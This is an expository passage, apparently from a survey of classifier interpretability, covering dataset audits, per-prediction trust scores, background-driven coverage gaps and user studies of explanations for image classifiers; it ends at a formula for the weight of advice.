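An auditor without access to a classifier's units can look for patterns in the images. In *Transparent medical image AI via an image–text foundation model grounded in medical literature*, Kim, Gadgil and colleagues (2024) trained MONET, a model similar to CLIP, on 105,550 skin images and accompanying text from medical publications. MONET scores how well any image matches a phrase such as "ulcer" or "purple pen", so experts don't have to label every image by hand. Board-certified dermatologists checked MONET's annotations, which the researchers found competitive with those of models trained on expert labels.

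One can use the scores to audit a dataset or a classifier. A dataset audit compares the scores of malignant and benign images. If pen marks are more common in the malignant images, a classifier trained on them could learn to rely on the marks. A classifier audit looks for concepts that are more common in the images the classifier gets wrong. It has the same weakness as Barlow, the error search described earlier, in that a concept can be more common in those images without causing the errors. For example, doctors may put pen marks on the lesions that are hardest to diagnose. Erasing the marks and running the classifier again would help to show whether they cause the errors.

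### The dispute over patients' race

Nobody can edit the signs of a patient's race in a medical image. Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images and reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, including X-rays from outside the training data. Obvious explanations such as body-mass index or the mix of diseases accounted for little of this. The networks could still predict race when the researchers cropped the images or degraded them heavily, so the predictions don't seem to depend on any particular region or level of detail.

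X-rays contain information about race, which raises the concern that networks trained to detect disease might use it. A common check is to train a probe to predict race from a disease network's activations. Glocker and colleagues (2023) examined such networks and concluded that a successful probe cannot establish that the network uses race to detect disease. They also found that true and false positive rates differed between racial groups. These differences shrank, but did not disappear, when they selected test patients to correct for differences in population and disease prevalence. Part of the apparent bias therefore came from the composition of the test set.

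Yang and colleagues (2024) concluded that disease classifiers use demographic shortcuts. They studied classifiers for X-rays, skin images and eye images, testing them on both the original collections and outside data. The X-rays came from six collections around the world. Correcting the shortcuts made the classifiers fairer on the original data, but the improvement often did not carry over to new hospitals. The fairest classifiers in new settings were often those that encoded the least demographic information.

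This link between encoding and fairness is a practical reason to prefer classifiers that encode less about race, but it does not prove that classifiers use race itself. If racial groups tend to visit different hospitals, a network that relies on differences between scanners could also encode race and treat the groups unequally. Removing a direction for race and measuring what changes would be a more direct test. The vision transformer that still responded to the black circle shows why a negative result would not be conclusive, because the network could carry the same information in other directions.

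## Scores that judge single predictions

A classifier that passes an audit will still give some bad answers, and one that fails may give many good ones, so users have to decide whether to accept each answer or send the picture to a person. Researchers have proposed many scores for this purpose, usually with a threshold below which the system declines to answer. The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, which has proved hard to improve on.

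### Distance to the nearest examples

The trust score in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* rests on the idea that a picture should lie closer to training examples of its predicted class than to examples of any other class. It takes two steps:

1. For each class, drop a fixed share of the most isolated training examples. An example is isolated if one has to go far from it to find ten examples of its class. This should remove mislabelled and freak pictures.
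2. Measure the distance $d$ from the new picture $x$ to the nearest remaining example of each class, and compute

$$\text{trust score} = \frac{d(x, \text{nearest other class})}{d(x, \text{predicted class})}$$

Suppose a layer has only two units, and a new picture gives the activations (3, 4).

| Class | Nearest remaining example | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| cow | (6, 8) | 5 |
| camel | (3, 6) | 2 |
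| horse | (11, 10) | 10 |

If the classifier predicts "cow", the nearest other class is "camel" and the trust score is 2/5 = 0.4. If it predicts "camel", the score is 5/2 = 2.5. A score below 1 is a warning because another class lies closer than the predicted one.

The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about how the classes are distributed, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. The guarantee covers only unreasonable answers rather than all errors, because even the best possible classifier gets ambiguous pictures wrong.

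On simpler data, the trust score's lead over confidence shrank as the classifier became more accurate. For image classifiers trained on digits and small photographs, the score offered little or no improvement over confidence when computed from the activations of the last layers. The paper calls its result on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 "essentially a negative result". The choice of layer made little difference.

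Later scores build on the same idea. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) combines the classifier's outputs with the distances to several neighbours in every class. *TRUST* (2025) describes a score that is high for common patterns and low for rare poses and mislabelled pictures. Computing this score can take several seconds per picture, which is too slow for real-time use.

### Checking for features that a class should have

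Distances don't show which features make a picture resemble its class. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2020), in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts*, checked whether each answer fits a set of concepts. They defined one concept for each pair of classes, as whatever those two classes share and the others lack, so they needed no human labels for the concepts. Ten classes give 45 concepts, nine of which belong to "dog". They trained an extra layer to detect the concepts from a hidden layer's activations, and accepted an answer only if enough of the 45 results matched those expected for the predicted class. If the classifier answers "dog", the nine dog concepts should be present and the other 36 absent. If the extra layer misses one dog concept and wrongly detects one of the others, 43 of the 45 results match, or 96%.

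| Dataset | Accuracy, all pictures | Accuracy, passed | Accuracy, failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89% | 93% | 48% | 9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92% | 99% | 77% | 30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59% | 65% | 30% | 16% |

The check clearly separates better answers from worse ones, but Nanda and colleagues found that confidence did about as well once they adjusted it to match the classifier's real accuracy and accepted the same share of answers. The check's advantage was against adversarial attacks. On CIFAR-10 it caught at least 98% of pictures altered by three of four attacks, and 41% of those altered by the fourth. To pass the check as well, an attacker had to change the picture more than ten times as much, and people could usually see the change.

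The concepts may not be proper reasons for the label. Every dog picture is treated as showing all nine dog concepts, so the extra layer learns only from the class labels. If cows and sheep both stand on grass in the training pictures, the layer can learn grass as the concept they share. A cow classifier that relies on grass could then pass the check on a picture of an empty pasture.

Ghobrial, Hond and colleagues (2023), in *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions*, had people choose the features. They studied a program that draws boxes around people in photographs, and used separate detectors to look for a face, a palm and legs inside each box. The score is

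$$TS = \sum_z \beta_z\, a_z\, R_z$$

where $R_z$ is the overlap between feature $z$ and the box, $a_z$ is 1 if the overlap is at least 70% and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_z$ is a weight, which they set to 1 for every feature. With invented overlaps of 0.9 for a face, 0.8 for a palm and 0.5 for legs, the score is 1.7, because the legs don't count.

This improved precision, the share of accepted boxes that contain a person, by about 20% on average. The gain was about 40% when the program accepted boxes at low confidence, and there was no gain when it required high confidence. When the list of features included only faces, the score did worse than confidence on a measure that also counts missed people. It did better than confidence only after Ghobrial and colleagues added legs to the list.

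A score like this would flag a prediction of "cow" for an empty pasture, since no detector would find horns or hooves there. But for a cow on grass, it can't show whether the classifier relied on the cow or the grass, because the score is equally high either way.

### Monitoring the latent space

A layer's space of possible activations is often called its latent space. Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer (2022), in *An Explainable and Actionable Mistrust Scoring Framework for Model Monitoring*, monitor it with a method called TRUST-LAPSE, which flags inputs that look unlike the training data. Its main part is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much each class normally varies:

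$$d(h) = \min_c\, (h - \mu_c)^{T}\, \Sigma_c^{-1}\, (h - \mu_c)$$

Here $h$ is the picture's list of activations, $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, and $\Sigma_c$ describes the spread of the class around that average. With a single unit, a deviation of 3 counts as 9 if the class has a standard deviation of 1, but as 1 if the standard deviation is 3. TRUST-LAPSE multiplies this distance by a second score, based on cosine similarity to a sample of training examples. A sample of 2% of the training set worked almost as well as the full set.

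For images, the method then compares the latest 25 scores with 25 scores from the training sample and tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. One odd image may mean little, but 25 in a row suggest a change, such as a new scanner in a clinic.

In the main image test, a network trained on CIFAR-10 also received photographs of house numbers, which fit none of its classes. TRUST-LAPSE distinguished the two kinds of input with an AUC of 0.81, against 0.78 for the best alternative. On simulated streams of pictures that switched between familiar and unfamiliar sources, it was nearly 99% accurate for over 95% of them. Both tests measure how well TRUST-LAPSE detects unfamiliar inputs. Bhaskhar and colleagues did not measure how well it finds ordinary errors on familiar kinds of pictures, which is what the trust score is meant to do.

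### TrustVLM

CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with the phrase for each class, without any further training. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, add a comparison with other pictures. Their method, TrustVLM, averages the representations of 16 example pictures per class to make a prototype $P$. After CLIP has chosen class $\hat{y}$ for a picture, TrustVLM adds the picture's similarity to that class's prototype to CLIP's confidence:

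$$\kappa = \text{confidence} + \cos\big(E, P_{\hat{y}}\big)$$

$E$ is the picture's representation. It can come from CLIP's image encoder, but a separate network, DINOv2, gave the best results. If CLIP mistakes a dog for a seaplane, $E$ should not be very similar to the seaplane prototype, which lowers the score.

The table gives averages over two groups of datasets. The first has ten specialized datasets, covering subjects such as flowers, aircraft and textures, and the second has ImageNet and four variants of it. The AUC here measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. The last two columns give the share of wrong answers that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of the right ones.

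| Datasets | AUC, confidence | AUC, TrustVLM | Errors accepted, confidence | Errors accepted, TrustVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialized | 0.822 | 0.870 | 70.1% | 54.5% |
| ImageNet and variants | 0.811 | 0.832 | 70.4% | 63.4% |

The AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.95 on flowers but hardly changed on cars. More than half of the errors still pass this threshold, so a high score does not guarantee that a prediction is correct.

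Dong and colleagues also compared TrustVLM with ORCA, which checks pictures against concepts that a language model lists for each class. With one version of CLIP, the average AUC over three datasets was 0.822 for confidence, 0.833 for ORCA and 0.877 for TrustVLM. ORCA also changes some of the answers, so the methods were not ranking exactly the same errors. Still, checking concepts seems to have improved only slightly on confidence alone in this comparison.

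### Which scores read activations

The scores differ in how much access they need. Two scores in the table below are even simpler than confidence. The maximum class score is the highest class score before conversion to probabilities, and the margin is the difference between the two highest class scores.

| Score | What it reads | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, margin, maximum class score | Outputs only | Nothing |
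| Feature-presence score | Outputs and the picture | A detector for each feature |
| TrustVLM | Outputs and an image encoder's representation | A few labelled pictures per class |
| Trust score | Usually the classifier's activations | Labelled training examples |
| Conformity check | The classifier's activations | An extra trained layer |
| TRUST-LAPSE | The classifier's activations | A sample of training pictures |

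The trust score can also be computed from raw pictures or another network's representations. Even scores computed from the classifier's own activations do not test which activations produced the answer. The search for outlying relevance in CLIP, described earlier, comes closer because it flags a picture when one direction contributes far more than usual for the class. But if a class usually appears on grass, a large contribution from grass is normal for that class, so the search does not flag the picture for it.

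### When the background makes a picture look typical

A prediction can look typical of its class because the background is typical. The earlier two-feature bird classifier shows how this affects a trust score. Its object evidence was +1 for a water bird and −1 for a land bird, and its background evidence was +1.5 for water and −1.5 for land. Water birds on water therefore lie at (1, 1.5), and land birds on land lie at (−1, −1.5). Suppose step 1 of the trust score has removed the few training birds on mismatched backgrounds.

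A new water bird on land lies at (1, −1.5), at a distance of 2 from the land birds and 3 from the water birds. The classifier wrongly answers "land bird", and the trust score is 3/2 = 1.5, which wrongly indicates that the answer is trustworthy. A better classifier that answered "water bird" would get 2/3, which wrongly indicates that its answer is suspect. The score is wrong for the same reason as the classifier, because it measures distance in a space where the background matters more than the bird. Keeping the mismatched examples would help, but only if the training set contains some.

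TrustVLM has a milder form of this problem. Dong and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, where about 15 of 16 randomly chosen water birds from the training set will be on water. A prototype averaged from them therefore represents water as well as birds. With prototypes from the more balanced test set, TrustVLM's AUC was 0.798, compared with 0.767 for confidence. Its lead was smaller with prototypes from the training set.

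Low confidence gives some indication that a classifier relied on an object's surroundings. Among the wrong answers that Kang and colleagues studied, their index of reliance on patches outside the object was highest when confidence was below 25%. But this sign is missing when the classifier relies on the background and is confident in its answer.

### Coverage gaps

Declining to answer creates its own problem if the system declines mostly on one kind of picture. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) examined five datasets with spurious correlations and found that declining to answer mainly helped the groups on which the classifier was already accurate.

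Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, examined how the choice of score affects this. They used three models without further training: OpenAI's CLIP, a CLIP model trained on the public LAION collection, and SigLIP. A model answers only if its score $s(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. Coverage is the share of pictures it answers, and the coverage gap compares this with the least-covered group $g$:

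$$C(\tau) = P\big(s(x) \ge \tau\big), \qquad \Delta(\tau) = C(\tau) - \min_g C_g(\tau)$$

They compared the margin with the maximum class score on two datasets. For Waterbirds, they used the usual four groups. NICO++ has photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts: autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water. For each score, they set a threshold at which the model would answer about 80% of a separate set of pictures, without using group labels. The scores affected only whether the model gave its answer. Each cell in the table gives the result for the margin, then for the maximum score.

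| Dataset and model | Coverage gap, points | Error in the worst group | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, OpenAI CLIP | 13.3 → 4.2 | 28.1% → 26.1% | 9.8% → 12.2% |
| Waterbirds, LAION CLIP | 22.0 → 4.0 | 25.7% → 25.4% | 7.3% → 9.2% |
| Waterbirds, SigLIP | 15.6 → 6.2 | 5.3% → 7.1% | 1.5% → 3.0% |
| NICO++, OpenAI CLIP | 6.1 → 6.4 | 11.3% → 16.7% | 6.6% → 10.9% |
| NICO++, LAION CLIP | 7.3 → 4.7 | 8.8% → 15.4% | 5.2% → 9.3% |
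| NICO++, SigLIP | 9.6 → 5.3 | 2.6% → 9.1% | 1.9% → 5.8% |

Error rates cover only the pictures that the model answered. With the margin, the LAION model answered 82% of all Waterbirds test pictures but only 60% of those in its least-covered group. The maximum score removed most of this gap but raised the overall error rate. The changes in worst-group error on Waterbirds are too uncertain to favor either score. But with a larger OpenAI model, the maximum score clearly raised worst-group error, by 7.4 points.

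Birds on mismatched backgrounds are harder to classify, so a gap would be reasonable if the model declined only where it was likely to be wrong. But these birds also tended to have smaller margins when the model classified them correctly. In pairs of correctly classified birds, one on each type of background, the bird on the matching background had the larger margin 67 to 72% of the time. Sahoo and colleagues also compared the margin with a rule that makes the same number of errors overall but spreads its refusals without regard to group. For OpenAI's CLIP, the error in the worst group was 22.7% with that rule and 28.1% with the margin.

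### Swapping the backgrounds

To test whether the background itself changes the margin, Sahoo and colleagues made 23,176 composite images, four for each test bird, keeping the bird's position and size fixed. They measured how much the margin changed when they replaced a land background with water or the reverse, and divided this by the change when they used another background of the same type. The second change serves the same purpose as Mixed-Same in ImageNet-9, because it includes the effects of pasting and of a new scene.

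The ratio was 1.67 for OpenAI's CLIP, 1.56 for LAION's and 1.39 for SigLIP. The test required a ratio reliably above 1.5, which SigLIP did not meet. A ratio of 1.67 means that a new background of the same type moved the margin 60% as much as a background of the other type, so land and water are only part of the background's influence. As expected, accuracy rose when mismatched birds were moved to matching backgrounds and fell when matched birds were moved to mismatched ones.

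The maximum score is less sensitive to the swap for a simple reason. Let $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ be the two highest class scores, $\mu$ their average and $\delta$ the margin:

$$\mu = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2}{2}, \qquad \delta = \ell_1 - \ell_2, \qquad \ell_1 = \mu + \frac{\delta}{2}$$

Suppose both classes start at 25, a water bird adds 3 to "water bird", and the background adds 2 to the class it suits.

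| Water bird | "water bird" | "land bird" | Margin | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On water | 30 | 25 | 5 | 30 | 27.5 |
| On land | 28 | 27 | 1 | 28 | 27.5 |

Moving the bird to land lowers the margin by 4 and the maximum by 2 but leaves the average unchanged. The average also hardly distinguished the two kinds of swap in the experiment, with ratios of 1.04 to 1.09. It varies between real pictures for many other reasons, which further obscures the background's effect on the maximum score.

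### Why neither score won on both datasets

That dilution also makes the maximum score worse at finding errors. The average mostly reflects how well a picture matches the phrases overall, while the margin reflects how clearly one class outscores the next. On Waterbirds, the margin contains so much information about the background that diluting it closes a large gap. On NICO++, the same six contexts occur with all 60 kinds of object, so a context probably does less to favour one class over another. The margin's gap was smaller there to begin with, and diluting the margin weakened a good signal of error with little benefit.

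To test whether the smaller gaps were useful, Sahoo and colleagues compared the maximum score with the margin mixed with random numbers. Declining at random leaves no coverage gap but doesn't lower the error rate, so a useful score should do better than a partly random one. On Waterbirds, the maximum score's error rates were 2.1 to 3.3 points lower than the partly random margin's at the same gap. On NICO++, the maximum score did worse than the partly random margin for OpenAI's CLIP and about the same for the other two models.

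Other scores had the same problem. Averaging the margin over flipped and cropped copies of a picture lowered overall error on both datasets, but left gaps of 13.5 to 23.6 points on Waterbirds. Sahoo and colleagues also designed a score to detect sensitivity to the scene. It combined the margin with how much the margin changed when they added phrases such as "in a forest" or "on a lake" to the class names. Its gaps were 11.0 to 25.1 points on Waterbirds, and on NICO++ they were larger than the margin's for all three models.

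The effect of a score's ranking on coverage follows an exact rule. Let $\pi_g$ be group $g$'s share of the pictures, and $A_g$ the chance that a random picture from the group scores higher than a random one from outside it. Averaged over all levels of overall coverage $c$, the group's shortfall is

$$\int_0^1 (c - C_g)\, dc = (1 - \pi_g)\Big(\frac{1}{2} - A_g\Big)$$

If a group makes up 11% of the pictures and $A_g$ is 0.3, its coverage is on average 0.89 × 0.2, or about 18 percentage points, below overall coverage. A developer can therefore compare scores before choosing a threshold, but only if the pictures are sorted into the right groups. When a dog classifier relies on red collars, sorting the pictures by grass, snow and sea may reveal no coverage gap, even if the system declines to answer for most dogs without a collar.

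## Studies with human participants

In some studies, participants judge which objects are alike, and researchers use those judgments as the standard for checking how a network's internal representation groups the objects. In others, participants act as users who see a classifier's answers, or an explanation of them, and decide whether to rely on the classifier. Users can come to trust a classifier more without getting better at telling a good classifier from a bad one.

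### The odd one out

Researchers often collect similarity judgements by showing people three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. The answer shows which two pictures they find most alike, without asking them to rate similarity as a number. Many studies use THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Hebart and colleagues (2020) gathered 1.46 million answers about these photographs from 5,301 online workers, and the dataset later grew to 4.70 million from 12,340 people.

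Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, tested neural networks on the same task. For each pair of pictures in a triplet, they computed the cosine similarity of the network's two representations. The network's odd one out is the picture that is not in the most similar pair. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets in which the network's odd one out matches the human answer.

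Suppose a representation has only two numbers, one for green texture and one for being an animal. A lizard has the values (3, 1), a fern (3, 0) and a dog (0, 3).

| Pair | Similarity | Similarity with the animal number multiplied by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard and fern | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Lizard and dog | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Fern and dog | 0 | 0 |

The network pairs the lizard with the fern and picks the dog as the odd one out. Most people would presumably pick the fern. Multiplying the animal number by 4 changes the network's choice to the fern, so the representation already contained the necessary information, but with too little weight.

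Guessing gives an accuracy of 33.3%. No network can reach 100%, because people disagree with one another. A triplet of a knife, a table and a candelabra is harder than one of a cat, a dog and a candelabra. Hebart and colleagues estimated from 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets that the highest possible accuracy is about 67.2%.

### What predicts agreement with people

Muttenthaler and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers hardly agreed with people any better. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy was only 0.099 across the networks they tested. The format of the task does not explain this, because ImageNet accuracy predicted success well when the right answers came from the broad categories of CIFAR-100 instead of from people.

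The training objective and training data affected agreement with people more than the network's design did. Copies of ResNet-50 trained with different objectives had substantially different scores, while networks of different designs trained with the same objective scored about the same. Networks trained on captioned pictures, or on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, agreed better with people. Networks represented food and animals much as people do, but matched people less closely on sports equipment and objects associated with royalty.

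Mahner and colleagues (2025) found that networks give more weight to visual properties, relative to semantic ones, than people do. The lizard example shows how this can produce a different odd one out from the one people choose.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested whether new weights could bring the answers closer together. They learned a linear transformation of each representation that made the human answers as probable as possible. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of pictures $i$ and $j$ after the transformation, the probability that $a$ and $b$ are the closest pair among $i$, $j$ and $k$ is

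$$p(a,b) = \frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

Multiplying the animal number by 4 is a simple transformation of this kind. The learned transformations substantially improved agreement on new objects, and also improved it on two other datasets in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by likeness. So the networks encode much of the information people use to judge likeness, even where the original distances do not reflect it.

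However, such fitting makes networks harder to compare. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports that the distances in different networks typically correlated at 0.2 to 0.5 before fitting, but were much more alike afterwards. A high score after fitting may therefore be weak evidence of how the original network represented the pictures.

A network can also score well on odd-one-out tasks by using a shortcut. Given pictures of a cow, a horse and a shark, people will choose the shark. A network that encodes only grass and water will do the same if the cow and the horse stand in pastures. An experimenter would have to include pictures such as a cow on a beach to distinguish this network from one that encodes animals.

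### Training networks to agree

Researchers have also used the human answers as training data. The THINGS triplets combine objects at random, so the answers mostly reflect broad categories such as animals and vehicles. Training on them alone could blur finer distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) describes an early attempt that added a second objective to preserve the network's original local structure. According to *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), the resulting network agreed better with people and improved on various vision tasks.

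Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, extended this to a much larger set of pictures with a method called AligNet:

1. Transform the representation of a large vision model so that it predicts the human answers on THINGS. This model, the teacher, reached an accuracy of 61.7%.
2. Group ImageNet pictures into clusters by the teacher's representation, and use the clusters to draw new triplets.
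3. Have the teacher assign a probability to each possible answer.
4. Fine-tune other networks until their own similarities give nearly the same probabilities.

The study tested the networks on new human answers at three levels. Broad triplets contain objects from very different categories, fine triplets contain objects from the same category, and boundary triplets test where one category ends and another begins. The last column shows how consistently people answered.

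| Triplets | Networks before | Networks after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The largest gains were on broad triplets. Networks could score higher than people because answers were scored against the majority answer, which individuals often did not give. The fine-tuned networks also tended to be less certain about triplets that took people longer to answer. Before fine-tuning, one vision transformer represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruit because of their texture, colour or background. Afterwards, it represented lizards as more like other animals.

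### Agreement and robustness

The fine-tuned networks were also more robust. When Muttenthaler and colleagues gave classifiers a single labelled example per class, fine-tuning improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also helped when the test pictures showed subtypes of a class that were not in the training pictures. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

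This is good evidence that training for agreement can make a network more robust, but weaker evidence that it removes shortcuts, because none of these three tests isolates a spurious feature. A network could do better on ImageNet-A by recognising unusual poses while still relying on grass to recognise cows. Measuring the background gap before and after fine-tuning would test more directly whether the training removes shortcuts.

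More robust networks do not necessarily agree more with people. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) cites work in which networks trained to match activity in monkeys' visual cortex became more resistant to adversarial attacks and behaved more like people. But it also cites evidence that adversarially trained networks may not use human-like features unless researchers train them to.

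Agreement may also make a network easier for people to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models and found that their interpretability to people was strongly correlated with agreement on broad similarity, but not with benchmark performance. Nor was interpretability significantly correlated with how much the models relied on the same regions of a picture as people. With only six models, though, the study could easily have missed even a moderate correlation.

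### Wolves on snow

In the best-known study of people as users, *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In the 20 training photographs, every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's appearance.

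The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with explanations and answered the same questions again.

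The explanations came from a method called LIME, which greys out patches of a picture in many random combinations and records the classifier's output $f(z)$ for each altered picture $z$. It then fits a simple weighted sum $g$ of the patches that remain visible, $z'$, by minimizing

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

The factor $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to altered pictures that are close to the original $x$. LIME also limits the number of patches in the sum, and the patches with the largest positive weights form the explanation.

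| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The second row is fairly strong evidence that the explanations helped the students find the cue. The first row is harder to interpret. Every student judged the same bad classifier, so trust would also have fallen if explanations made people wary of all classifiers. There was also no control group, so some students may have changed their minds because they looked at the two errors again.

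To measure judgement, a study also needs a sound classifier, as in the user studies by Adebayo and colleagues described earlier. Let $a$ be the share of people who accept the sound classifier and $b$ the share who accept the bad one. Then

$$\text{trust} = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad \text{judgement} = a - b$$

Suppose that without explanations $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.4$. If explanations lower these to 0.5 and 0.1, trust falls from 0.6 to 0.3, but judgement stays at 0.4. If they lower only $b$, to 0.1, trust falls to 0.45 and judgement rises to 0.7.

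Ribeiro and colleagues tested people's judgement directly in an experiment with text. Participants chose between two classifiers that labelled documents as Christian or atheist. One was more accurate on the original test set (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Participants who saw explanations were good at picking the classifier that did better on the new pages.

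People who understand a classifier should be able to predict its answers. Colin and colleagues (2022) tested whether heatmaps help people do this, and found that how useful they were varied widely between three scenarios. The wolf experiment was a favourable case for explanations because the snow and the animal are in different parts of the picture, and the students already knew about spurious correlations.

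### Units that people find clear

Dreyer and colleagues used human ratings to check the measures that SemanticLens computes for single units. One of these, clarity, is the average similarity between the CLIP vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ of the crops that activate a unit most:

$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

The other two measures estimate how similar two units' concepts are and how polysemantic a unit is. Dreyer and colleagues recruited over 218 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them such crops. The computed measures correlated with the human judgements at above 0.74. A developer can therefore estimate how readable thousands of units are without asking people about each one.

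In another task, participants saw example pictures for three concepts and had to pick the one that did not belong. The computed measures often did better than the participants. Dreyer and colleagues caution that people on this marketplace have a financial reason to work quickly, so more careful participants might have done better.

These ratings measure how easy a unit is to understand, not whether understanding it helped anyone judge a classifier more accurately. A unit whose crops all show palm trees would get a high clarity score, but it would be a bad reason to classify an image as "ox".

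### Believing a model because of its concepts

Concept bottleneck models, which predict a label from named concepts, give users a short list of reasons for each answer. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, proposed a score for such models that shares its name with the measure in SemanticLens but is calculated differently. It combines sparsity $s$ (the share of concepts that are inactive for a picture), precision $p$ (the share of active concepts that are really present) and accuracy $q$:

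$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{1/s + 1/p + 1/q}$$

A low value for any of the three lowers the score. On a collection of bird photographs, one model had an accuracy of 83.2%, but only 15% of its active concepts were right, and its Clarity was 0.33. Another had an accuracy of 77.5%, but 54% of its active concepts were right, and its Clarity was 0.72.

Fifty participants each looked at 30 pictures with the concepts a model had found in them. They judged from the concepts alone whether the model had classified each picture correctly, on a scale from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). Panousis and Marcos call a model's average rating its trust. Trust had a correlation of 0.97 with Clarity and 0.94 with precision alone. Its correlation with accuracy (−0.47) was not statistically significant.

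The reported significance levels come from comparing only eight models, too few to show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does. More importantly, this kind of trust does not measure how well participants judge a model, because someone who always answered "almost sure it's right" would give every model the highest possible trust, however often it was wrong. The study shows that people find a model more believable when it names the right features. Testing whether they also recognize its errors would require comparing each rating with whether the model was right about that picture.

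### Deciding with a model's help

Bogani, Debole and colleagues made that comparison in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), using two studies with 705 participants in total. In one, 342 people sorted photographs of two similar sparrows, Le Conte's and Savannah. Each person saw ten photographs, and the model was right about eight of them. One group worked alone, and a second saw the model's label. A third also saw which of six concepts, such as "striped chest", the model had detected. A fourth could correct these concepts and see whether the label changed.

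The table gives the participants' accuracy. Most values in the last column can be calculated from the other two columns only to within about five points.

| Support | All photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 89% | 60% |

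Both groups that saw concepts were significantly more accurate than people working alone, but not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the label. The gains came from photographs that the model classified correctly. On photographs that it misclassified, people with its help appear to have done worse than people without it, but those differences were not significant. On this task, then, people benefited mainly by following a model that was usually right.

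Changing the concepts may have helped people more than just seeing them. In the fourth group, 30 of the 86 people never changed a concept. The other 56 reached an accuracy of 86%, significantly higher than the 79% reached by people who saw only the label, and were right on 65% of the photographs that the model got wrong. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that these 56 may have been more careful. But leaving out the inactive participants did not raise accuracy in the other study, which used emails, so self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

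In the email study, where participants classified each message as legitimate or fraudulent, concepts did help people resist the model's errors. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its label. Overall accuracy was about the same in both groups.

Neither study found a significant difference in overall trust between the groups that had a model's help. Compared with people who saw only the label, people who corrected concepts agreed less that the model could outperform a novice. In the sparrow study, the people who corrected concepts were also the most accurate. Seeing a model make mistakes about a bird's chest or throat may be a good reason to think less of it, even when the model helps a person decide.

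### Sonographers and explanations

Research on doctors often measures trust by asking them about it. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with greater trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. In one of the positive studies, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but we can't tell from this whether they would have trusted a faulty model just as much.

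*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) also measured behaviour. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They did this three times, at least a day apart: first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The model sorted images into 13 age ranges by comparing parts of them with parts of its training images, and the explanation showed the matching parts.

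The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate. It fell to 14.3 when they also saw explanations, but this second change was not statistically significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better on average by copying its estimate every time.

To measure how far the model influenced someone, the study used the weight of advice:

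$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

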